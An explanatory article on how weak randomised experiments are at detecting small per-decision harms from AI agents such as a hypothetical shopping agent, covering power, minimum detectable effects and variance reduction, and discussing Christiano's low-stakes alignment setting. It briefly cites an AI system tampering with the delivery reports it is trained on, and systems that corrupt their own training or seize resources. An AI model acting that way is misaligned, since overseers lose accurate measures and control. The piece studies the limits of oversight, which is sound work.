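# Statistical limits on detecting harm from many small AI decisions

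## Outcome-based oversight and the argument for it

Outcome-based oversight means judging an AI system by its measured effects on people or organisations, without inspecting its individual decisions. The idea is most attractive where a system makes very many decisions and each one matters little. Shopping agents, AI programs that search, compare and pay on a user's behalf, are a current example. Meta released one, Muse, in September 2026, and within about six weeks more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them use it daily, shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase is over $200. OpenAI's rival agents, Dots, can also make purchases, and in December the company opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with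 Meta Muse*).

A hypothetical agent of this kind has 10 million users, who each make one purchase of about $200 a month through it. The agent pays on average 5 cents more per purchase than a careful shopper would have paid for the same goods. Hardly anyone would notice 5 cents, but together the users lose $500,000 a month, or $6 million a year.

Tests of real models make a loss of that size plausible. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had AI agents choose among listings that were identical except that one cost less. When the price gap was small, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 missed the cheaper listing about 9% of the time. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, missed a 1% discount in more than 63% of trials. Errors were less common with larger price gaps and newer models, so today's agents probably do better. Still, an agent that missed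 a $2 saving in 9% of its purchases would cost its users an average of 18 cents a purchase, more than three times the loss in the example.

Sellers can also increase the loss. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed language models pairs of matched products and added one sentence to one of them, such as a claim that it was a best-seller. They then raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. Six such sentences each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the premium needed to bring that down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or $3.20 to $42.80 on a $200 item. Not all of that premium is a loss to the buyer, because a sentence about thousands of satisfied customers may carry real information about quality. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale, which gives the company an interest in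 the sale going through as well as in the buyer getting a good price.

### Reviewing purchases or measuring results

The obvious way to look for such a loss is to have a reviewer open the record of a purchase, look at the listings that were on offer, and judge whether the agent chose well. Volume makes this hard. If the 2.5 million people who use Muse daily each gave it one decision a day, and each decision took one minute to review, the work would take more than 5,000 people eight hours every day. AI reviewers could do much of it, but someone would then have to check the AI reviewers.

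A single purchase also seldom provides evidence of harm. An agent that picks a best-seller at $203 over a matching product at $200 has made a defensible choice. The fault, if there is one, is a tendency to choose that way across millions of purchases, which can be seen only in the aggregate. In CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*, the retail analyst Neil Saunders expects more people to hand over the work of comparing deals across sites. Buyers who no longer compare deals do not see what they passed up, so they are poorly placed to notice the tendency.

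Outcome-based oversight compares what happens to people who use the agent with what happens to similar people who do not. It does not require anyone to judge whether each choice was sensible or to understand why the agent made it.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, illustrated the trade-off in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. Suppose an AI system writes emails for someone. The person can rate each email before it goes out, but a system that has sent a hundred billion emails may predict far better than its user which wording will get a reply. The person can instead wait for the reply and rate the whole exchange, or look back after three years and judge how much the system's choices helped the friendship. Waiting makes the rating easier because the results are known, but Christiano worried that a longer wait also gives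 the system more room to manipulate the measures on which the rating depends.

### Random assignment, noise and power

Comparing users with non-users can mislead if people choose which group to join. People who install a shopping agent may be richer or busier than those who do not, and they may already have been paying more for their purchases. Random assignment removes this problem. The company decides by lottery who gets the agent, and those who do not get it form the control group. Before the agent does anything, the two groups differ only by chance, so a later difference too large to be due to chance is evidence that the agent had an effect.

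The control group can also keep an old version of the agent while the others receive a new one. This comparison is useful because upgrades can change behaviour unintentionally. When Google replaced a preview of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the products the model chose most often changed, and that its bias shifted from the bottom row of the page to the top.

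The more people's spending varies, the larger the difference that chance can produce between the groups. Suppose people spend an average of $200 a month on the kind of goods the agent buys, with a standard deviation (SD), the typical distance from that average, of $100. Suppose also that the agent affects only the prices people pay, not what they buy. The company puts 20,000 people in each group and compares average spending after a month. The standard error measures how far off that comparison typically is by chance. For two groups of n people each, it is SD × √(2/n), which here is $100 × √(2/20,000), or $1. Making the groups four times as large would halve the standard error.

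Analysts have to choose how big a difference counts as an alarm. A common rule sets the threshold at 1.96 standard errors in either direction, here $1.96. With a harmless agent, chance alone then produces a difference beyond the threshold in 5% of tests. Such a result is a false alarm. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect is real, and it depends heavily on that size:

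| True extra cost per person | Chance that the test raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| $0 | 5% (false alarms) |
| $0.05 | 5% |
| $1.00 | 17% |
| $2.00 | 52% |
| $2.80 | 80% |
| $4.00 | 98% |

An agent that costs each user $4 a month would almost certainly set off the alarm. The agent in the example, at 5 cents, sets it off about as often as a harmless agent does, so the lack of an alarm with these 40,000 people is almost no evidence against a 5-cent loss. A test's minimum detectable effect is, by convention, the effect it detects with 80% power, which is $2.80 here.

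### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In 2021, Christiano defined exactly what it means for a decision such as a purchase to matter little. In a low-stakes setting, people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters, where "long" means much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system.

Christiano wanted to isolate a manageable part of alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. If no handful of decisions can do serious damage, developers need not foresee every odd situation. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but developers train it on the new cases and its behaviour improves before much goes wrong. They still need a good objective to train on, and this is the part Christiano wanted to study. The assumption that a few decisions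 can't do serious damage is demanding, because it excludes any system that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) restates the formal version. A system makes T decisions in a row. The bound on the damage from one decision is ρ, the largest difference in expected value that any single choice can make. The latency, k, is the number of decisions that pass before the system has learned from a given one. The target is a total value within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would have achieved, where O(…) means "at most some fixed multiple of".

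The argument for the target starts by splitting the total shortfall into single decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value if the system chooses y at step t and behaves well ever after. Let yₜ be its actual choice and aₜ the choice of an aligned system. Then Uₜ(yₜ) equals Uₜ₊₁(aₜ₊₁), because both describe the same history, in which the real system acts through step t and good behaviour follows. The total shortfall therefore equals the sum of the differences Uₜ(aₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ), each of which is at most ρ. For a well-behaved class of problems called convex problems, standard theory shows that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, keeps such a sum down to the order of √T. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano has only informal reasons for expecting something similar there.

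The square root is the important part of the target because it lets the total allowed shortfall grow with the number of purchases while the average per purchase shrinks towards zero. Suppose ρ is $200, so that the worst the shopping agent can do is waste a whole purchase, and k and the fixed multiple are both one. The target then allows a shortfall of $20,000 over 10,000 purchases, or $2 each, and $2 million over 100 million purchases, or 2 cents each.

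Delays in retraining quickly weaken this target. The shortfall can never exceed ρT, so with a multiple of one the target adds no guarantee until √T is larger than k. If the company retrains its agent once a month, the agent makes 10 million purchases in between, and T would have to pass 100 trillion. Counting one day of the whole service as a single decision lowers the threshold. Then k is 30 and the target becomes informative after 900 days, but ρ has to cover everything the agent could do wrong in a day. Christiano's condition is that ρk, the damage the system could do before retraining, must be small compared with the total value at stake.

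Whether a given use meets that condition is open to argument. Buhl and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, needed the condition for a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular use. Their system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They think it plausible that this use is low-stakes, partly because the agent runs in an offline data centre that the developers regularly reset, and because they assume that the agent is not extremely superhuman. A shopping agent with access to a bank account and the open web has none of that isolation, although a spending limit would prevent some of the harm it could do.

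Christiano warned that AI could still make things go badly wrong in a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. The world could deteriorate in many small pieces, each of which humans cannot understand. He also admitted that nobody can compute the true differences in Uₜ. The best choice may depend on facts about the world on which people get no feedback for years. He settled for the weaker aim that the system should do as well in expectation as an aligned one, given what people know at the time.

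### From low stakes to monitoring

A company with millions of users and a good experimentation team might nevertheless draw a comforting conclusion from the low-stakes setting. The argument for that conclusion is a reconstruction, and Christiano does not make it:

1. No single decision, and no small number of decisions, does much harm.
2. Serious harm must therefore accumulate over many decisions.
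3. Accumulated harm shows in measured outcomes.
4. It shows early enough for the company to correct the system.

So monitoring outcomes is enough, and nobody has to inspect the decisions.

In Christiano's low-stakes setting, the training signal could come either from measured outcomes or from people who judge the decisions themselves. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues uses human judges, who read a debate between two AI systems about the right answer. Low stakes therefore do not by themselves imply that oversight should be based on outcomes.

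Premise 1 holds only for some systems. It fails for a hypothetical system that Christiano described to Filan, which works well except that in one of every quadrillion decisions it starts killing people. Good average performance would not make that system safe. The premise is reasonable for a shopping agent with a spending limit, and premise 2 then follows by arithmetic. If a purchase can waste at most $200, losing $1 million takes at least 5,000 purchases.

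The dispute is over premises 3 and 4. Harm can add up across a population while each person's loss stays small. The agent in the example takes $500,000 a month from its users as a group, but the measured outcome is spending per person, where the loss is 5 cents against a standard deviation of $100, or one part in two thousand. Premise 3 also assumes that the company measures the thing that matters and that the measurements stay accurate. In the same interview, Christiano gave the example of an AI system that runs a warehouse and learns from reports on how well deliveries went. If training has taught the system to pursue good reports, it has an incentive to tamper with them.

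Premise 4 adds a deadline, so Christiano's admission about feedback that takes years is relevant here, as is the time a test must run. If the evidence against the shopping agent takes two years to collect, its users will have lost $12 million by then, and the company will probably have replaced the version that was tested.

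## The smallest effect an experiment can detect

The 40,000-person test of the shopping agent has a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of $2.80 a month, which is 56 times the 5 cents the agent actually costs each user. Deriving that figure also gives the number of people a company would need to test to detect a smaller loss.

The test raises an alarm when the measured difference between the groups exceeds 1.96 standard errors. With large groups, the measured difference follows a bell curve centred on the true effect, and 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. An alarm in 80% of tests therefore requires a true effect 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 standard errors in all. For n people in each group, a 5% false alarm rate that covers both directions, and 80% power:

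MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × SD × √(2/n) ≈ 3.96 × SD/√n

*Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) gives a general form of the same formula, with other numbers in place of 1.96 and 0.84 for other false alarm rates and levels of power. With 1.96 and 0.84, solving for n gives about 15.7 × (SD/MDE)² people per group. Technology companies, which call such experiments A/B tests, often round the 15.7 up to 16. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) describes this rule of thumb as widely adopted in universities and industry.

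The MDE is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it requires four times as many people, and cutting it to a tenth requires a hundred times as many.

| People per group | MDE in SDs | MDE if the SD is $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.125 | $12.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | $3.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.0125 | $1.25 |
| 1 million | 0.0040 | $0.40 |
| 10 million | 0.00125 | $0.13 |
| 100 million | 0.00040 | $0.04 |
| 1 billion | 0.000125 | $0.01 |

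To detect a loss of 5 cents a month, the company would need about 63 million people in each group, or 126 million in total, but the agent has only 10 million users. If all of them took part, half with the agent and half without, the minimum detectable effect would be 18 cents a month, and the test would have a 12% chance of detecting the 5-cent loss. The company could also run the test for longer. If each person's spending were unrelated from one month to the next, 13 months with 10 million people would provide about as much information as one month with 126 million. Because spending habits persist, the test would take longer than that unless the analyst could adjust for them.

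### Twenty-five advertising experiments

Advertisers also need to detect very small effects, because an online ad costs so little per person that a tiny increase in sales pays for it. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 randomised experiments that large American retailers and financial firms ran with Yahoo. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and the median one reached more than a million people. The researchers could link the ads each person saw to that person's later purchases, including those in physical stores.

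Most people buy nothing from a given retailer in a given fortnight and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation of sales was typically about ten times the mean. Lewis and Rao built a representative campaign from the median figures of the 19 retail experiments. Over two weeks, customers spend an average of $7 each, with a standard deviation of $75, and the ads cost 14 cents per person. If half of the sale price is profit, extra sales of 35 cents per person bring in 17.5 cents of profit, a 25% return on the advertising. Such a campaign would be very successful and would raise sales by 5%, but that increase is only 0.0047 standard deviations.

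The t-statistic is the measured effect divided by its standard error. With 2 million people, half of whom see the ads, the representative campaign has an expected t-statistic of 3.30. Lewis and Rao look only for an increase in sales, so their alarm threshold is 1.65. They would miss the effect about 5% of the time. With 200,000 people, the expected t-statistic falls to 1.04, and they would miss the effect 74% of the time. The two-sided threshold of 1.96 would raise the miss rates to about 9% and 82%.

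The actual experiments were no more sensitive than this example suggests. Only ten of the 25 experiments could reliably tell a campaign that broke even from one that had no effect on sales. Three could reliably tell a 50% return from a zero return. None could reliably tell a 10% return from zero, which is closer to the choice an investor normally faces. To do that, the median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people, and the median experiment at a financial firm 1,241 times as many. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the journal version of Lewis and Rao's work, concluded that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks of data.

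They also imagined an advertiser that could randomise a Super Bowl commercial and show it to 50 million people. By their estimate, a firm needs annual revenue of about $2.1 billion to afford the commercial. If its profit margin is 50%, its revenue must also be below about $3.5 billion to tell a 10% return from zero, because a larger firm's ordinary sales add more noise. No firm could both afford the commercial and tell a 5% return from zero.

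These results carry over to the shopping agent because the formula depends only on the size of the effect and the SD. The invented example's SD of $100 a month is realistic by this standard, since Lewis and Rao's $75 a fortnight would come to $106 a month if sales in successive fortnights were independent. An agent that shops at many retailers would probably face a larger SD in dollars than any one of them. But the loss of five cents a month is only 2.5 cents a fortnight, a fourteenth of the 35 cents that the representative campaign needed, so detecting it takes about 200 times as many people.

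### Comparisons without random assignment

A company that cannot recruit 126 million people for an experiment may still have records of billions of ordinary purchases. It could compare people who use the agent with people who do not, adjusting for the differences it knows about. More records shrink the standard error of that comparison, but they do not reduce the bias from differences the company fails to adjust for.

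Lewis and Rao give an example of how large selection bias can be. Suppose an ad costs half a cent to show and each extra purchase brings $30 in profit. The ad breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy, which raises the purchase rate by one sixtieth of a percentage point. Suppose also that, because advertisers target likely buyers, the people who see the ad were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than those who don't. Comparing the two groups then gives an estimate whose bias is 600 times the ad's true effect.

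Lewis and Rao describe this as a 10% higher chance of buying and call it very modest targeting, but the bias is 600 times the effect only if the chance is ten percentage points higher, which would be a lot for most products. If targeting picked out people with a 5.5% chance of buying instead of 5%, the bias would be 30 times the effect, which is still far too much for the comparison to be useful.

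Even extensive statistical adjustment can still leave large errors. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, took 663 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook, set aside the control groups, and tried to recover the true effects by comparing people who had seen the ads with those who had not. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user and two advanced statistical methods. In the randomised data, the median campaign raised purchases by 5%. The estimate was 24% with the better method and 64% with the other. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods, because Facebook did not record everything that determined who saw which ad.

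Long-running data can have the same fault. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) cites a 21-month experiment on the number of ads at Pandora, a music streaming service. Several non-randomised methods gave biased answers in that experiment, and some got the direction of the effect wrong.

A comparison of the shopping agent's users with non-users would have to be far more accurate than any of these, because the 5-cent loss is 0.025% of monthly spending. If users would have spent $201 without the agent while similar non-users spend $200, that $1 difference is 20 times the harm. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, advise being suspicious of any non-randomised method said to be more precise than an experiment, which seems right here.

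### The undetected total

The MDE describes harm to one person, but a company with many users also needs to know what that harm adds up to. Suppose all N users take part in the experiment, so that each group has N/2 people. The formula then gives an MDE of 5.6 × SD/√N. Once everyone has the agent, a loss of that size costs the users as a group N times as much:

Undetected total = 5.6 × SD × √N

The name is slightly loose, because a test would catch a loss of exactly this size four times in five. With Lewis and Rao's SD of $75, the figures for two weeks are:

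| Users, all in the experiment | MDE per person | Undetected total |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $4.20 | $42,000 |
| 1 million | $0.42 | $420,000 |
| 100 million | $0.042 | $4.2 million |
| 1 billion | $0.013 | $13 million |

The middle column of the table is reassuring, because it shows that a company with a billion users can rule out all but very small losses per person. With that many users, the MDE is 1.3 cents a fortnight, or 35 cents a year, which hardly anyone would notice. If people spend $7 a fortnight, the MDE falls from 6% of their spending with a million users to 0.2% with a billion.

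The last column shows that the total harm that can escape detection grows with the number of users. A thousandfold increase in users makes it about 32 times larger, and $13 million a fortnight is about $345 million a year. This square-root growth resembles Christiano's target for low-stakes settings, except that his target uses the square root of the number of decisions rather than the number of people.

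Both readings assume that the company withholds the agent from half of its users. In practice it will usually test a new version on a small fraction and then release it to everyone. If it tests 1% of a billion users, each group has 5 million people, and the MDE is 13 cents a fortnight. After release to everyone, the undetected total is about $133 million a fortnight, or roughly $3.5 billion a year, which is ten times the figure for the full experiment. The undetected total grows with the square root of the number of users only if the experiment grows in proportion to the service. A company that always tests on 2 million people has an MDE of 30 cents however many users it has, so its undetected total grows in direct proportion to the number of users.

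### People as the unit of analysis

Purchases by the same person resemble one another. For example, someone who buys for a large family or likes expensive brands will repeatedly spend more than average. So if ten million users, split evenly into two groups, make 100 purchases each, half a billion per group is the wrong sample size to use in the formula.

If the correlation between any two of a person's purchases is r, then m purchases by that person count for as much as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 purchases count as about nine, and no number of purchases by one person can count for more than ten. Getting past that limit requires more people. A large volume of decisions therefore gives outcome-based oversight much less statistical power than it appears to.

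Analysts who treat related observations as independent get too many false alarms. Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, built 500 sham experiments from Facebook records by comparing random groups of users whom the site had treated identically, so any difference a test reported was a false alarm. When they treated every observation as independent, two weeks of data on search results produced false alarms nearly 50% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. When they treated each user as a unit, the rate fell to 5% or less. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, warns of the same error in AI testing, where researchers often sample a model's answers repeatedly.

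Products can also link the results of different people. If the agent steers thousands of users to one best-seller, a price rise on that product changes what all of them spend at once. Bakshy and Eckles ran simulations where the treatment changed how people responded to particular items, and found that accounting for users alone was not always enough. In one moderate case, ranges that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so only 87.5% of the time.

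A company cannot solve this problem by randomly assigning each purchase to a group if the outcome is measured per person, as monthly spending is. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) explains that the unit being assigned cannot be smaller than the unit on which the outcome is measured, or the same person ends up in both groups.

### Exaggeration by weak tests

Suppose the company tests all 10 million users for a month and the alarm goes off, although this is unlikely. The standard error is 6.3 cents, so an alarm requires a measured difference of at least 12.4 cents, about two and a half times the true loss of 5 cents. Any alarm would therefore exaggerate the size of the effect by at least that factor. In the 40,000-person test, the threshold of $1.96 is 39 times the true loss, and 44% of alarms would have the wrong sign, showing the agent saving its users money.

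This happens because the tests that pass the threshold are those in which chance pushed the estimate far from the truth. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a calculation by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin for a study with 6% power. Significant results from such a study would exaggerate the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

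An exaggerated result can also make the next test too small. Suppose the true loss is 5 cents but the company measures 15. A follow-up just large enough to detect 15 cents has a ninth of the people needed to detect 5, so it will probably find nothing. If engineers changed the agent in the meantime, they may wrongly conclude that they fixed the problem.

A common correction pulls each estimate towards the average effect of earlier changes, more strongly when the test is noisy. The weight on the new estimate is σ²/(σ² + τ²), where σ is the SD of the true effects of earlier changes and τ is the standard error of the new test. If earlier changes to the agent had effects averaging zero with an SD of 5 cents, a measured loss of 15 cents with a standard error of 6.3 cents would shrink to 5.8 cents. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) cautions that the correction is only as accurate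 as the company's estimate of σ.

Companies that can run stronger tests do not always do so. Kessler (2026), in *Rewarding Noise*, argues that product teams have a reason to prefer many weak tests when managers take the estimates at face value, because some will come out well by luck. In 2024, one customer-facing part of Amazon switched to corrected estimates. The number of tests fell by about 15%, and the typical standard error fell by more than 30%. New rules for launching products took effect at the same time, so Kessler cannot say how much of the change was due to the correction.

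### No significant harm and harm below a margin

A test with few people will seldom find significant harm, which helps a team that only has to show there was none. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which an AI upgrade lowers a performance score by 0.20, the developer will accept a drop of at most 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. If the developer blocks the upgrade only when the measured drop is significantly larger than 0.05, the upgrade passes 56% of the time. If the developer instead requires evidence that the drop is smaller than 0.05, it passes 0.08% of the time.

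A noisier test makes the lenient rule more likely to pass the same harmful upgrade. With a standard error of 0.30, that chance would be 87%. Under the strict rule, the chance would rise to 1.6%, and it could not exceed 5% however noisy the test was.

The strict rule is non-inferiority testing. Before the experiment, the developer chooses a margin, the largest acceptable harm. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something of practical importance, such as a service agreement, rather than on a round number. After the experiment, the developer calculates a 95% confidence interval, which runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured effect to 1.96 above it. Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect 95% of the time. The experiment shows that the harm is below the margin only if the whole interval is below it.

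Suppose the test on all 10 million users measures an extra cost of 3 cents a month. The standard error is 6.3 cents, so the interval runs from a saving of 9.4 cents to a loss of 15.4 cents. The interval includes zero, so the company can truthfully report no significant harm. But the interval also includes the real loss of 5 cents, and even a loss of 15 cents, which would cost the users $1.5 million a month. The agent passes the non-inferiority test if the margin is 20 cents but fails if it is 10 cents.

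*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised about 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI support. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between scheduled screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. To pass, the AI system had to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it narrowly did. The data are compatible with a 35% reduction in these cancers and also with an 18% increase, which would mean about 32 more per 100,000 women screened.

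Some technology companies, including Spotify, use both kinds of rule (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024, *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*). A Spotify team that hopes to increase music listening might have to show that podcast listening has not fallen by more than a set margin. For app crashes, it might only have to show no significant increase. A change must pass every non-inferiority test, so adding more of these tests does not make a harmful change more likely to pass, but it does make a harmless one less likely to. With ten independent outcomes and 80% power on each, a harmless change would pass all ten only 11% of the time, so the company needs more people in the experiment or wider margins.

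*Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) reports that practitioners often abandon non-inferiority tests because acceptable margins are usually much smaller than the improvements companies design their experiments to find, and so require larger samples. These practitioners go back to checking whether the confidence interval includes zero.

Researchers can at least be open about what a null result leaves undecided. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) bought fake endorsements for new software packages to see whether criminals could spread malicious code that way, and detected no effect on downloads. They say that even one organisation adopting a malicious package could matter, but that their experiments were too weak to detect such a subtle effect and that a strong enough experiment would be nearly impossible to design.

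For the shopping agent, the margin depends heavily on whether the company considers the loss to one user or to all of them. A margin of 1% of spending is only $2 a month per person, but $20 million a month across all 10 million users. If the company decides that users as a group should lose no more than $1 million a month, the margin is 10 cents per person. By the same sample size formula as before, with the margin in place of the MDE, the company needs about 31 million people to have an 80% chance of passing a truly harmless agent. With the 10 million it has, the smallest margin it can use at that power is 18 cents per person, or $1.8 million a month in total.

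## Reducing noise and where the reduction stops

Even with all 10 million users in the experiment, the shopping agent's company has an MDE of 18 cents a month, while the true loss is 5 cents. The company has no more users to add, but it can lower the SD, because much of the variation in spending probably comes from people's lasting habits. Variance reduction removes these predictable differences before the analyst compares the groups.

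### Subtracting past behaviour

The standard method for reducing noise is CUPED, short for "controlled-experiment using pre-experiment data". Deng, Xu and colleagues introduced it in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (2013) and tested it on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. According to Zhang, Wan and colleagues in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026), Netflix, Meta, Walmart and TikTok's owner ByteDance now use versions of it.

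Random assignment can put slightly heavier spenders in one group by chance. Suppose the people who got the agent had spent 80 cents more each, on average, than the other group in the month before the experiment. Part of that gap would carry over into the experiment even if the agent had no effect. If 70 cents of every extra dollar usually persists into the next month, the analyst subtracts 56 cents from the difference in average spending during the experiment.

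This amounts to replacing each person's Y with Y − θX, where θ is the share that persists, here 0.7. The variance (the square of the SD) of the new quantity is

Var(Y − θX) = Var(Y) − 2θ Cov(X, Y) + θ² Var(X)

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how far X and Y move together. The value of θ that makes this smallest is Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). Putting it back into the equation leaves

Var(Y) − Cov(X, Y)²/Var(X) = (1 − ρ²) × Var(Y)

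where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. Because the MDE is proportional to the SD, it shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation ρ | Variance removed | Reduction in MDE | People needed for the same MDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 29% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 40% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 56% | 19% |
| 0.995 | 99% | 90% | 1% |

Deng and colleagues removed about 50% of the variance at Bing, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.7 between the predictor and the outcome. Bing could get the same power with half the users or in half the time. That is valuable to a company that runs thousands of experiments a year, but it lowers the minimum detectable effect (MDE) by only 29%. Cutting the MDE to a tenth would require predictors that explain 99% of the variance.

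### Predictions from many variables

A company usually knows more about its users than last month's spending. A machine-learning model can combine everything recorded before the experiment, which X now stands for, into one prediction per person, g(X). Najmi and Keselman (2026), in *Optimal Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, write the adjusted estimate as the difference between the groups' average outcomes minus the difference between their average predictions:

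(mean Y with the agent − mean Y without it) − (mean g(X) with the agent − mean g(X) without it)

Random assignment makes the second bracket zero in expectation for any g, provided the analyst chose g without using the results of the people it is applied to. A poor prediction makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

The proviso matters because a flexible model can come close to memorising its training data. If the analyst trains it on the same people whose results it then adjusts, its predictions for the agent's users will include some of the extra 5 cents, and subtracting them will hide part of the loss. Guo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Variance Reduction in Online Experiments*, warn that this could severely shrink the estimated effect. The remedy is cross-fitting, which in Najmi and Keselman's version has five steps:

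1. Divide the people at random into two or more parts.
2. Set one part aside and train the model on the rest, including the fact of who had the agent.
3. For each person in the part set aside, predict spending with the agent and spending without it, and combine the two into g.
4. Calculate the adjusted difference for that part alone.
5. Repeat for every part and average the results.

Two parts are enough when the data are plentiful and the effects small. The best way to combine the two predictions in step 3 is

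g(x) = (1 − γ) × E[Y(1) | x] + γ × E[Y(0) | x]

Here γ is the fraction of people who have the agent. E[Y(1) | x] is the average spending with the agent for people whose records look like x, and E[Y(0) | x] is their average spending without it. If 1% of people have the agent, the prediction for spending with the agent gets 99% of the weight, because the average of a small group is much noisier than that of a large one and an accurate prediction helps most there.

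Getting these weights wrong can make an estimate much noisier. Zhang and colleagues report that a common version of CUPED, which fits a single θ to everyone, more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of ByteDance's experiments. A single θ mostly reflects the larger group, so it can fit the smaller one badly if the new product changes how past behaviour relates to later behaviour. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a separate θ for each group. Guo and colleagues use a similar safeguard when adjusting with machine-learning predictions. They include the predictions as a covariate in a regression instead of subtracting them directly, and they prove that in large samples the adjusted estimate is never noisier than the unadjusted one.

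These refinements make little difference when the harm is as small as 5 cents. Predictions of a person's spending with and without the agent are then almost the same, so g is the best available forecast of what each person will spend.

### The floor

Better forecasts run into a limit, which follows from the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The first term on the right is the variance of the predictions, or how much expected spending differs between people with different records. The second is the average variance among people with identical records. A perfect forecast removes only the first term.

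Najmi and Keselman use this law to prove that their g is the best possible. Any other choice adds noise in proportion to its average squared distance from the best one. When effects are small, the share of variance that remains is therefore roughly the forecast's mean squared error divided by the original variance. A company can calculate this share from old data before spending money on an adjustment system.

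Suppose that half of the variance in monthly spending comes from lasting habits and half from one-off events, such as a broken washing machine, that are unrelated from month to month. Any two months then have a correlation of 0.5, and adjusting for one earlier month removes only 25% of the variance. The average of the previous twelve months measures each person's habits more accurately, so its correlation with the current month is 0.68, and adjusting for it removes 46%. Adding more months can never remove more than 50%, because earlier spending does not predict the current month's one-off events.

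Other kinds of data might lower this floor. For example, a person's messages may reveal that they are about to move house and will soon buy furniture. But the company would have to read those messages, which would increase surveillance of the people the monitoring is supposed to protect. *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data* (Lin and Crespo, 2024) points out that privacy policies and limits on data retention can make even ordinary histories unavailable. Some washing machine failures would also be impossible to predict from anything recorded before the experiment.

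Guo and colleagues tested their method on simulated data for which they could calculate the floor exactly. Their better model narrowed the confidence interval to 62% of its unadjusted width. Perfect knowledge of how the outcome depended on the earlier data would have narrowed it only to about 56%.

The limit also applies to methods used before the experiment. Momozu, Uehara and colleagues (2025), in *Subset Selection for Stratified Sampling in Online Controlled Experiments*, sorted customers of Mercari, a Japanese online marketplace, into groups with similar purchase histories and sampled from every group. On data from a coupon campaign, this beat a version of CUPED that used a single variable. Sampling this way removes the noise caused by differences between the groups' average spending, but the variation within each group remains.

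### Measured gains

The largest gains on real data come from Facebook. Guo and colleagues took 48 outcomes that the company commonly monitors, mostly measures of user engagement and app performance. For each, they randomly split about 400,000 users into two groups that Facebook treated identically. Adjusting for three weeks of earlier data on dozens of related measures reduced the variance of the comparison by 72% to 74% on average and halved the width of the confidence intervals. Without the adjustment, the same precision would have required 5.44 times as many people on average.

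Most of that gain came from the simplest predictor, the past value of the same outcome. Machine learning reduced the variance left after that adjustment by a further 19%. Engagement is also a favourable case, because people who open an app every day one week usually do so the next. Purchases are probably less regular, so the shopping agent's company should expect a smaller reduction.

Adjustment can also shorten experiments. Pankratev (2026), in *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments*, simulated tests that switch whole regions between an old system and a new one at random times, a design common among delivery and ride-hailing companies. With the unadjusted analysis, the tests needed about two weeks to reach 80% power. With the best adjusted analysis, which combined a machine-learning forecast with a correction for how often each region happened to get the new system,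 they needed about three days. This analysis removed 79% of the variance, compared with 75% for the forecast alone and 20% for CUPED.

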